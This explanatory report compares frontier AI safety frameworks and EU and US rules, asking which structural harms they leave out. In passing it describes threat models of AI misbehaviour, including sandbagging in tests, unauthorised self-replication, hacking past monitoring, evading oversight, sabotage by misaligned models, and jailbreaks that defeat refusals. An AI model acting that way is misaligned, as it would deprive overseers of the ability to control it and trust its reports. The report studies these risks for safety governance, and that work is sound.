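# Which harms fall outside the risk categories of frontier AI safety frameworks

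## What is a frontier safety framework, and when does a harm fall outside it?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, sets out which severe risks it tests them for and what it will do if a test shows danger. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and listed twelve companies that have one, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

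The lists of dangers in these policies are short. METR found that the three most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Whether a harm is listed matters because the list guides what staff test before a release, and because regulators have begun to hold companies to what they wrote.

### From one company's policy to law

METR proposed the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic was trying to write rules for dangers that did not exist yet. Language models in 2023 were essentially chat interfaces, and nobody knew which abilities would arrive next or how soon. So Anthropic made its commitments conditional. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company must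 adopt stricter safeguards.

Governments took up the approach in May 2024, when Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework "focused on severe risks", to set thresholds at which such risks would become intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. The full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also contains a promise to "prioritize research on societal risks". That promise has no threshold and appears in a separate list of good practices, alongside cybersecurity and ways to tell users that an image is AI-generated. Anthropic, at least, still sets thresholds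 for severe risks and addresses societal risks through research.

The Seoul commitments were voluntary, but some of the duties are now required by law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though they consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. The White House still relies on voluntary promises, most recently an accord that six companies signed in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Apart from the dangers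 that the statutes specify, a developer can breach only what it chose to write in its framework, so the choice of risk categories matters more than it did in 2023.

### How the parts fit together: help with a biological weapon

Most frameworks cover biological weapons, and Anthropic has described its handling of them in unusual detail, so they make a good worked example.

The reasoning starts from a threat model, which describes a causal path from a model's abilities or behaviour to a particular harm. Roughly, the threat model here is that a very few of the many people with some scientific training might want to kill a great many others, but mostly lack the expertise. A model that answered their specialist questions at every stage, from obtaining a pathogen to releasing it, could supply that expertise. In the change notes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it expects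 the danger to come from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, most likely through a "universal jailbreak" (a trick that reliably defeats the model's refusals) rather than theft of the model.

A capability threshold turns this story into a test that a model either meets or does not. A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential and then use it. OpenAI's version, which METR quotes, counts only help beyond what a novice could have got from the tools available in 2021. Some baseline of this kind is necessary because libraries also provide some help. Anthropic has a further threshold for new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model meets that one if a well-funded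 team could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually before release, to judge whether it has crossed a threshold. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon, probing by outside experts, long virology problems, and attempts to get around the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic conceded in 2026 that its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But a good score in virology does not show that a novice with the model could build a weapon, so the company could not make a strong case that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available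 before such studies finish.

The safeguards follow from the threat model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes those for this threshold. Separate programs called classifiers read the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of weapon-related content. Anthropic does not aim to stop a user from learning the chemical formula of sarin, because its concern is long chains of practical help, and a single well-known fact adds nothing to them. More than a hundred security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, against theft. One limits how fast data can leave the servers, so copying so large a file would take a thief a long time.

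The last step is the release decision. Anthropic launched Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stronger safeguards in place, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Its rule required those safeguards unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and it could no longer show that.

This is the strictest form of the mechanism, and Anthropic has since loosened it. Until February 2026, its policy implied that the company would stop developing or deploying models if it could not get adequate safeguards ready in time. Version 3.0 removed that implication. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, largely accept this argument and note that the old promise had an escape clause. They still think the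 change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the current text, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide what happens to deployment. The board and a trust that helps govern the company must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparison with competitors' models. Crossing the weapons threshold therefore obliges Anthropic to maintain its protections and publish an account of the risk, but does not automatically oblige it to stop. Anthropic can still choose to, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

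### Four questions for any harm

One could go through the frameworks with a list of harms and tick off the ones that appear. That would overstate what they cover, because a phrase in a policy may have nothing behind it. The weapons example suggests a better test, in the form of four questions:

1. Does the developer name the harm in its framework?
2. Does the developer describe a threat model for it and set a threshold?
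3. Does anyone measure it?
4. Can the result change a release decision?

Frameworks cover harms to different degrees. Help with a biological weapon meets every criterion for coverage, though it meets the one on measurement somewhat less securely. Other harms are named but meet few, if any, of the other criteria.

A developer can name a harm in its framework with almost no effort, but frameworks provide hardly any way to bring in harms they don't name. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. The scores cover only written commitments. Staff may well do more than these require, but outsiders can't count on it.

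The societal risks in the Seoul commitments are named but have no threshold. METR's survey lists cyber operations among the threats covered by version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Williams and Freund note that they were never a formal category there, only a capability under "active assessment". Anthropic was assessing the capability without a threshold, and it dropped the reference in version 3.0. A harm can therefore fail the threshold question even while someone measures it, so the four questions are not strictly sequential. Thresholds can also be too vague to apply. Every company in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the wording relied on terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

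A framework can also set a threshold for a harm without testing for it. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies to AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress might upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Its framework therefore has a threshold and a rough threat model for the sudden automation of robotics research, but no test for it.

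A developer can judge that it has met that same threshold without testing a finished model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for AI research. The company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, and explicitly not on what it had observed in current models. Its acceptance of a trend as grounds for declaring a threshold crossed is a useful precedent for anyone concerned with slow harms, which a test of a single model before release would probably miss.

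The question about release decisions is the hardest to answer from outside, because executives can hold back a model for any reason. It is easier to tell whether a rule requires the finding to be reported to the people who decide. Anthropic has such a rule for the dangers in its policy. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report explaining why the benefits justify the risks, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the report. The report must cover the dangers for which the policy already sets thresholds, but including others is optional.

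### Harms that a company handles by other means

A company can still be working on a harm that fails all four questions. Anthropic wants to limit its framework to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It addresses other concerns through its Usage Policy, which governs what customers may do with its models, and through its research on societal impacts. It also issued a Public Benefit Report with chapters on democracy and on sharing the benefits of AI (Anthropic, 2026).

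These tools work differently from a threshold, however. A company enforces a usage policy against particular users, mostly after release. This can be quite effective. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that the company blocked multiple accounts whose activity could have supported bioweapons development. But enforcement depends on someone breaking a rule, so there is no account to close when a harm comes from millions of people using a model exactly as its maker intended. Research can detect and describe such a harm, but nothing in Anthropic's framework requires a worrying result from its societal research to delay a model's release. "Outside the framework" therefore means outside the chain that leads from a threat model to a release decision, even if the company is addressing the harm in other ways.

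Researchers call a risk structural when it arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions rather than from a single misuse or malfunction. Three structural harms are the most important ones that frontier safety frameworks omit. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Institutional dependency occurs when an organisation can no longer do or check its work without a particular AI system or supplier. Cognitive concentration occurs when people's thinking, writing and decisions become less varied because many of them rely on a few similar models.

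"Gradual disempowerment" is an established term with its own literature, but "cognitive concentration" is only a convenient label for several separate findings. Evidence for one of these findings does not automatically support the others.

Anthropic's framework has no threshold for any of these harms, though the company's definition of catastrophic risk probably covers gradual disempowerment. The definition includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and a world in which people had lost control of the economy and the state would presumably qualify.

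## Which harms do the AI companies' frameworks cover?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for biological weapons and for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI has none for loss of control as such, meaning people becoming unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation. None of the three has one for gradual disempowerment, institutional dependency or cognitive concentration, although a few passages in their frameworks come close.

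Companies revise these frameworks often. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July, as the latest. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest and the most likely to change. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach, but in September it was still classifying models under the 2025 categories. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal requirements.

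### Eight frameworks side by side

Most other developers have simpler lists. In the versions that METR surveyed in 2025, Meta covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Amazon and Microsoft add automated AI research, which Microsoft lists under advanced autonomy. xAI divides its list into malicious use and loss of control.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a joint framework in 2025. It has limits, called red lines, for cyberattacks, biological threats, manipulation and loss of control. The two organisations also name "systemic risks", meaning the effects of AI spreading through society (EU law uses the term differently), but set no red line for them.

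| Developer | Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Yes, except nuclear | No | Yes | Yes, as sabotage by misaligned AI | No |
| OpenAI (2025) | Yes; nuclear under research only | Yes | Yes | Under research only | No |
| Google DeepMind (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a lower tier | Yes, exploratory |
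| Meta (2025) | Yes, except nuclear | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI (2025) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes, under autonomy | No separate category | No |
| Amazon (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes | Yes |

NVIDIA and Cohere start from harms in the particular domains where customers use a model, so they don't fit this grid. For Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, these harms include unlawful discrimination. This approach covers ordinary harms that the other companies handle elsewhere. But NVIDIA and Cohere still examine one application at a time, so they would probably miss a harm that appears only when thousands of organisations adopt the same model.

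### One category, several thresholds

Two companies with a "yes" for the same category may not both react to the same model. Automated AI research is the clearest example, because all three leading companies have tried to define it precisely.

Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second condition requires that progress runs at double the usual rate, that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and that the trend looks likely to lead to still faster progress.

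Doubling here means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. Anthropic gives an example in which developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together these multiply the effective scale of training by nine each year. Two such years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a single year at double speed must also multiply it by 81.

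OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of its main categories. A model is High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind also has two levels. One applies when a model has sped up AI progress "substantially" beyond historical rates. The other applies when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

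Anthropic sets its threshold for speed at a doubling in the rate of overall capabilities progress. OpenAI sets its threshold at a fivefold speedup, measured by the time between model generations, and Google gives no number. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they measure different things, but the companies could easily disagree about whether the same year of research had met the threshold.

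The consequences differ too. OpenAI requires only stronger security when a model reaches High in self-improvement, but at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends stricter protection of the model's weights and requires an assessment of the remaining risk before an external release or a high-risk internal one. Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep close logs of its own AI development, and get outside review of its Risk Reports.

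In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the acceleration test is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be far slower without AI. This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but it matters for slower harms. A laboratory could come to depend on AI for most of its research without meeting the test, provided that the pace of progress held steady. Only the test about replacing the whole research staff could then apply.

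It is hard to measure whether a model has crossed such a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Google DeepMind allows itself to use evidence about the pace of its own research as well as tests of the model. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into automating AI research than Google does, so its own experience is a fair guide to what a model can do.

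For weapons, the three companies agree more closely on considering how much help a model adds, but they choose different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, as METR noted, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023 as a baseline in its threshold for new kinds of weapon. A fixed baseline shows how far models have come in total, whereas each step might look too small to matter if a company compared each model only with its predecessor.

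However, the baseline can move again when a company decides whether to release a model. Google DeepMind may consider whether similar models with weak safeguards are already public when it decides if the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI may relax its requirements if it confirms that a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

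### What "tracked" and "research" mean

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the word "tracked" in nearly opposite ways. OpenAI's Tracked Categories belong to its top tier, and there are only three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Staff measure them for every deployment that the framework covers, and OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches the High level in any of them until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

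OpenAI promises much less for its Research Categories. It says it will develop threat models and ways of measuring the ability, and publish summaries where feasible. Four of the five concern models that act on their own or against their overseers. They are long-range autonomy, deliberately underperforming in tests ("sandbagging"), replicating without permission, and undermining safeguards. The fifth is nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI says nobody can fully study without access to classified information.

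OpenAI names several routes to loss of control, but none has its own threshold that could hold back a model. The framework addresses misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) mostly through its cybersecurity category. A model rated High in that category needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers this requirement. OpenAI's reason is that a model that could hack its way past monitoring might disable the company's means of tracking every other risk. OpenAI also suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards when a model reaches High in any Tracked Category, but it lists this only as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy.

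In April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". They sit below the Critical Capability Levels, which cover severe harm. One Tracked Capability Level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level when it can understand its circumstances and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

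A model at either tier must pass an assessment of the remaining risk before general release. At a Critical level, Google must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Misalignment has no Critical level, so Google addresses severe forms of it through the levels for automated AI research.

Google says it may add lower-tier levels for other risks as its threat modelling develops, so a harm does not necessarily have to be catastrophic to be covered by its framework. But it must still arise from an ability that a single model either has or lacks, which is a harder condition for a harm such as institutional dependency to meet.

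### Cyberattacks, with and without a threshold

Anthropic's threshold table has no row for cybersecurity. It has two rows for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI and one for automated research. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both set thresholds for hacking ability. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI defines two levels, High and Critical, in more detail. A model is High if it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. One way to reach Critical is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help.

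On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold. That month it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment, and said that its largest planned such run remained on hold. It also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Monitoring on this scale uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the threshold.

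The threshold was only part of the reason OpenAI slowed its work. The company was also responding to a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's rule for Critical models calls for a halt to further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but in August it described a partial halt, based on preliminary evidence, with some Astra training and testing continuing under stricter controls. For hacking ability, the answer to all four questions is still yes at OpenAI: the company names it, sets a threshold for it, measures it, and slowed its work partly because of what it found.

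Anthropic's framework has no separate threshold for the same ability, but the company may choose to include cyberattacks in a Risk Report. The framework's row on automated research also contains a very broad recommendation that would surely cover a devastating cyberattack. Once AI reaches the level described in that row, a developer should make a strong argument that no user or team, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing its models.

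The recommendation appears in a column of ambitious advice for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. It also concerns harms that users cause, so it would probably leave out gradual disempowerment.

### Passages that come close to the omitted harms

**Disruption of the balance of power.** Anthropic gives the fear of "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" as one reason for its threshold for automated research, but it tests only the part of this harm that concerns AI research.

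The link between the threshold and a decision is weak, because Anthropic's planned response might not prevent the disruption that justified the threshold. The response consists of better security, more monitoring, tests of the model's behaviour and published reports. Even if these measures prevented theft and misuse and the model behaved as intended, a company or country with lawful access could still cause that disruption by using the model to pull far ahead of everyone else.

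The word "rapid" also excludes a shift that takes twenty years. "Global balance of power" most naturally refers to relations between states, so it may not cover a case where people lose influence over their own governments and economies while the balance between countries stays much the same.

**Misuse by a company's own leaders.** In the same row, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict the ability of employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around internal rules on how they may use models. The concern is that insiders have tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and some could modify a model without permission. Google DeepMind is less concerned about insider misuse and considers background checks, access restrictions and similar controls sufficient for its current misuse thresholds.

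Anthropic therefore names the danger and describes how it could arise. It sets no separate threshold, because the advice takes effect when AI can automate research. Testing the model could not reveal what an executive intends, but Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, which might help. It is less certain that a warning would change a decision. The chief executive is one of the two people who approve each Risk Report, so he would help to judge evidence about himself. But the board and the trust that helps govern Anthropic also receive the report, the trust can demand an outside review, and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously.

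The advice addresses a malicious insider who wants to cause a catastrophe. It would not apply to an executive who openly and lawfully gained enormous influence because governments came to depend on the company's models.

**Heavy reliance on AI.** Anthropic's row on misaligned AI comes closest to covering institutional dependency. The threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to act autonomously and deceptively. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic heads the column "Capability or usage threshold", and this threshold depends on both, so the same model could be below it when used in a chat window and above it when used inside a government.

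But reliance appears only as a condition for sabotage. Anthropic gives no measure of what counts as "highly relied on", and the evidence it collects is mostly about the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of this threat on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. If those claims hold, Anthropic has made the argument that the threshold requires. A ministry could still be unable to do its work without the model, and that would not affect the release decision. Harm from dependence therefore fails the test at the first question, even though reliance is part of a threshold.

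**Structural risks.** Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to covering these. The company says that models able to do AI research could reduce "society's overall ability to manage AI risks", which could lead to severe harm through misalignment, misuse or structural risks. Its glossary defines many terms but not "structural risks", and the framework gives no example of how such risks could lead to severe harm.

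Google's framework therefore links structural risk to a threshold, but what Google measures is the speed or automation of AI research. When a model reaches a threshold for AI research, the company weighs how well its safeguards work, how the model tends to behave and how severe related events have been. These factors suit misuse and misalignment, but it is hard to see which of them would reveal a structural risk, or which of the listed safeguards, such as monitoring and alignment training, would reduce one. Google treats structural risk as a reason to watch automated research and does not assess it separately.

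OpenAI does not mention structural risks, but its cybersecurity category includes a diffuse harm very like one. One reason it gives for the High threshold is that automated attacks may upset the current balance between attackers and defenders by increasing the volume of existing kinds of attack. No single attack has to be catastrophic for this to happen, because the damage comes from many people separately carrying out attacks that have become easier.

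OpenAI can include this harm because it depends on an ability that staff can test before release. This suggests that a harm can be covered even if it is spread across society. Gradual disempowerment doesn't obviously depend on any such ability. A model might contribute to it simply by being useful, reliable and cheap, all qualities that developers are trying to improve.

### Whether companies look for harms they have not listed

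These near-misses would matter less if companies had a reliable way of finding new categories. The fullest evidence on this comes from a December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, from SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management. The study's 65 criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35% overall. The researchers calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found in any of the twelve. Every company could therefore improve its score substantially by copying its competitors, but the industry as a whole had not yet written down about half of what the study assessed.

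To score well on risk identification, a company must cover the risks already described in research, justify leaving any out, and look for unknown ones. One way to look for unknown risks is open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of dangers. Most companies scored near zero on this.

A score of 35% does not mean that a company's models are 35% safe, and other researchers might have chosen or weighted the criteria differently. Stelling and colleagues drew their standards from aviation and nuclear power, which have decades of accidents to learn from, while AI developers have to identify some dangers before anyone has seen them.

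A company could also score better on the search for unknown risks and still leave out structural harms. Open-ended testing can reveal an ability nobody expected, but a tester who spends a month with a model won't see whether hospitals or courts are losing the capacity to work without it. The requirement to justify exclusions would probably help more. Gradual disempowerment is a known risk that researchers have already described at length, and a company that had to explain every omission would need to say why it left this one out, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion.

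Two of the leading companies have rewritten their frameworks since the study. Anthropic now requires each Risk Report to state the company's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. Google DeepMind says it draws on internal lists of risks and outside research. It reviews its framework at least once a year and updates the risk domains "where necessary". OpenAI still uses its 2025 text, in which it promises to review its Tracked Categories periodically and consult academics, industry bodies and the US government.

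These provisions could allow a new category to be added, and Google's has the firmest timetable. But none of the three companies specifies what evidence from outside the laboratory, such as a measured decline in an institution's ability to work without AI, would oblige it to add one. OpenAI's current plans for expansion concern training runs instead. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says it is working on a framework for documenting the safety of large training runs. The guidelines it has proposed so far cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and the investigation of misaligned behaviour.

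## Which harms do governments require to be assessed?

The European Union requires the broadest assessment of frontier AI models. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including risks to society as a whole. California and New York focus on sudden disasters and count only harm from a single incident. China's government has published a long list of AI harms, though much of it is advisory.

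None of these governments explicitly requires every developer to assess gradual disempowerment, institutional dependency or cognitive concentration. The EU's open search could cover all three, but the developer decides whether it does, and very little about the results is public.

### What EU law counts as a systemic risk

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and Article 3 sets three conditions for a risk to qualify. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the company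 that builds a model to the businesses and people who use products made with it.

The law's definition covers a wide range of harms. "Society as a whole" could easily include a population that has lost its influence over the economy, and the harm does not have to be sudden or cause a minimum number of deaths. The definition limits the cause much more narrowly, because the risk has to be specific to frontier capabilities.

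This is awkward for slow harms, because a model at the frontier today will not stay there. Suppose a ministry adopts a frontier model in 2026, and by 2032 nobody on its staff can do the work without AI. By then the same work might need only a cheap model that nobody would call advanced. On a strict reading, the ministry's dependence would no longer be a systemic risk, even though it had worsened. On a looser reading, dependence could still count, because only frontier models can take over the hardest parts of the ministry's work, so each new generation may create dependence that earlier models could not have caused.

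### A compulsory list and an open search

The Code of Practice turns these general duties into a procedure. Signing is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories get a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume that a company following the Code is complying with the Act. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance another way.

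The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, gives signatories two routes for identifying systemic risks. One is a fixed list of "specified" risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to obtain.
- **Loss of control:** whether it comes from misalignment, self-replication, deception or a model's resistance to having its goals changed.
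- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

The other route is an open search, in which a signatory lists risks that its model could pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It has to draw on the many examples in Appendix 1.1, which include public mental health, democratic processes, economic security and concentration of power. It then analyses the characteristics and sources of each risk and decides which ones count as systemic.

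That decision matters because any risk the signatory includes goes through almost the same process as the risk from biological weapons. The signatory must write scenarios showing how the harm could happen, gather evidence, test the model, and estimate the harm's probability and severity. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. A harm found by the open search would therefore meet all four criteria for coverage if the signatory includes it, but may meet none if the signatory leaves it out.

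The Code also allows for evidence that model tests cannot provide. Its suggested methods include market analyses, surveys, interviews with the public and, after release, regular conversations with affected groups. Signatories should consider current adoption rates when identifying risks. They can treat the number of people and businesses using a model as a source of risk, along with the vulnerability of the social environment it enters.

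The two routes differ in how a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each specified risk, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other risks, it can choose different criteria if such tiers are unsuitable. A company could use this freedom to write criteria so vague that no model would fail them, but it could also write a better test than capability tiers allow. For institutional dependency, for example, it might limit the share of hospitals that could not keep treating patients through a week-long outage of its model.

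### How speed, reach and irreversibility steer the search

Appendix 1.2 of the Code lists the characteristics that signatories should consider. Three are essential and restate the Act's definition. Six more are "contributing" and strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic. The risk may increase with a model's capabilities or with its reach. It may materialise quickly, set off further risks, or be difficult or impossible to reverse. A small number of actors or events may also be able to cause disproportionate harm.

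A biological attack fits most of this list very well. Gradual disempowerment also fits several of the characteristics. It would probably grow with both capability and reach, lost influence in one area could lead to losses in others, and people with little power left would struggle to reverse the process. However, it would be slow, and it would not need a small group to cause it. The Code doesn't specify how many contributing characteristics a risk must have, so a signatory could reasonably include gradual disempowerment. An unwilling signatory could just as easily argue that it is slow enough for regulators to have time to react.

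The bias towards speed arose during drafting. In the first draft, the velocity of a risk could be "gradual, sudden, continuously changing", and the list of actors behind a risk included "none", for cases with no clear actor. These neutral descriptions fit structural risks closely. From the second draft onwards, the drafters replaced them with a list of features, among them high velocity but not gradualness, that count in favour of including a risk.

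### How the list changed across four drafts

Independent experts appointed by the AI Office as Chairs and Vice-Chairs wrote the Code over nine months, with hundreds of submissions from companies, researchers and campaigners. The experts cut the compulsory list from six risks to four, keeping automated AI research as part of loss of control and moving discrimination to the examples. They also briefly included several harms closer to the structural ones, then removed them.

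| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Under loss of control | Under loss of control | Under loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Example | Example |
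| Homogenisation of knowledge | Under manipulation | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Reliance on a few models | Not named | Example | Not named | Not named |
| Human agency | Example | Example | Not named | Not named |
| Democratic processes | Example | Example | Example | Example |
| Concentration of power | Not named | Not named | Not named | Example |

"Homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge" is very close to cognitive concentration. The first draft listed it as a possible result of large-scale persuasion and manipulation. That was an odd place for it, because people's ideas can become more alike without anyone manipulating them. The drafters may have removed it simply to make the category tidier.

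The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came closest to including institutional dependency. It would have required signatories to consider failures caused by "system-wide reliance on a small number of models". This would have covered many organisations failing at once, but not, for example, a single court that could no longer check its AI system's work.

According to the second draft, the drafters also looked for risks that major international guidance already recognised, that a developer could meaningfully assess, and that someone had already shown how to assess, at least in part. These practical conditions are sensible for a rule that companies must follow within months, but they also favour harms that companies were already testing for.

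#### The complaint that the list followed the companies

Hugging Face spoke up for smaller developers during the drafting. Its *EU AI Act* (2024) argued that the drafters had based the first draft on the priorities of a few large companies, probably because those companies would find them easiest to accept. People outside the industry then had to fight harder to get their concerns recognised.

Hugging Face's main example of a missing harm was careless deployment on a very large scale. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, and Hugging Face suggested that errors in AI-generated code could do something similar. This could happen without a malicious user, whereas three of the six categories in the first draft depended mainly on malicious use. Hugging Face proposed starting from mechanisms such as inappropriate use in critical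 settings, and giving independent researchers more of the work of defining and studying the risks.

Some of Hugging Face's argument now looks weaker. It called loss of control "speculative" and considered help with biological weapons a remote concern, but Anthropic, for one, can no longer show that the biological risk is low. Hugging Face also had a commercial reason to oppose rules that large companies could afford more easily than small ones. But its complaint about missing harms doesn't depend on the listed ones being unlikely, and the drafters never fully answered it. They later dropped discrimination from the compulsory list, although Hugging Face had considered it one of the two best-grounded categories.

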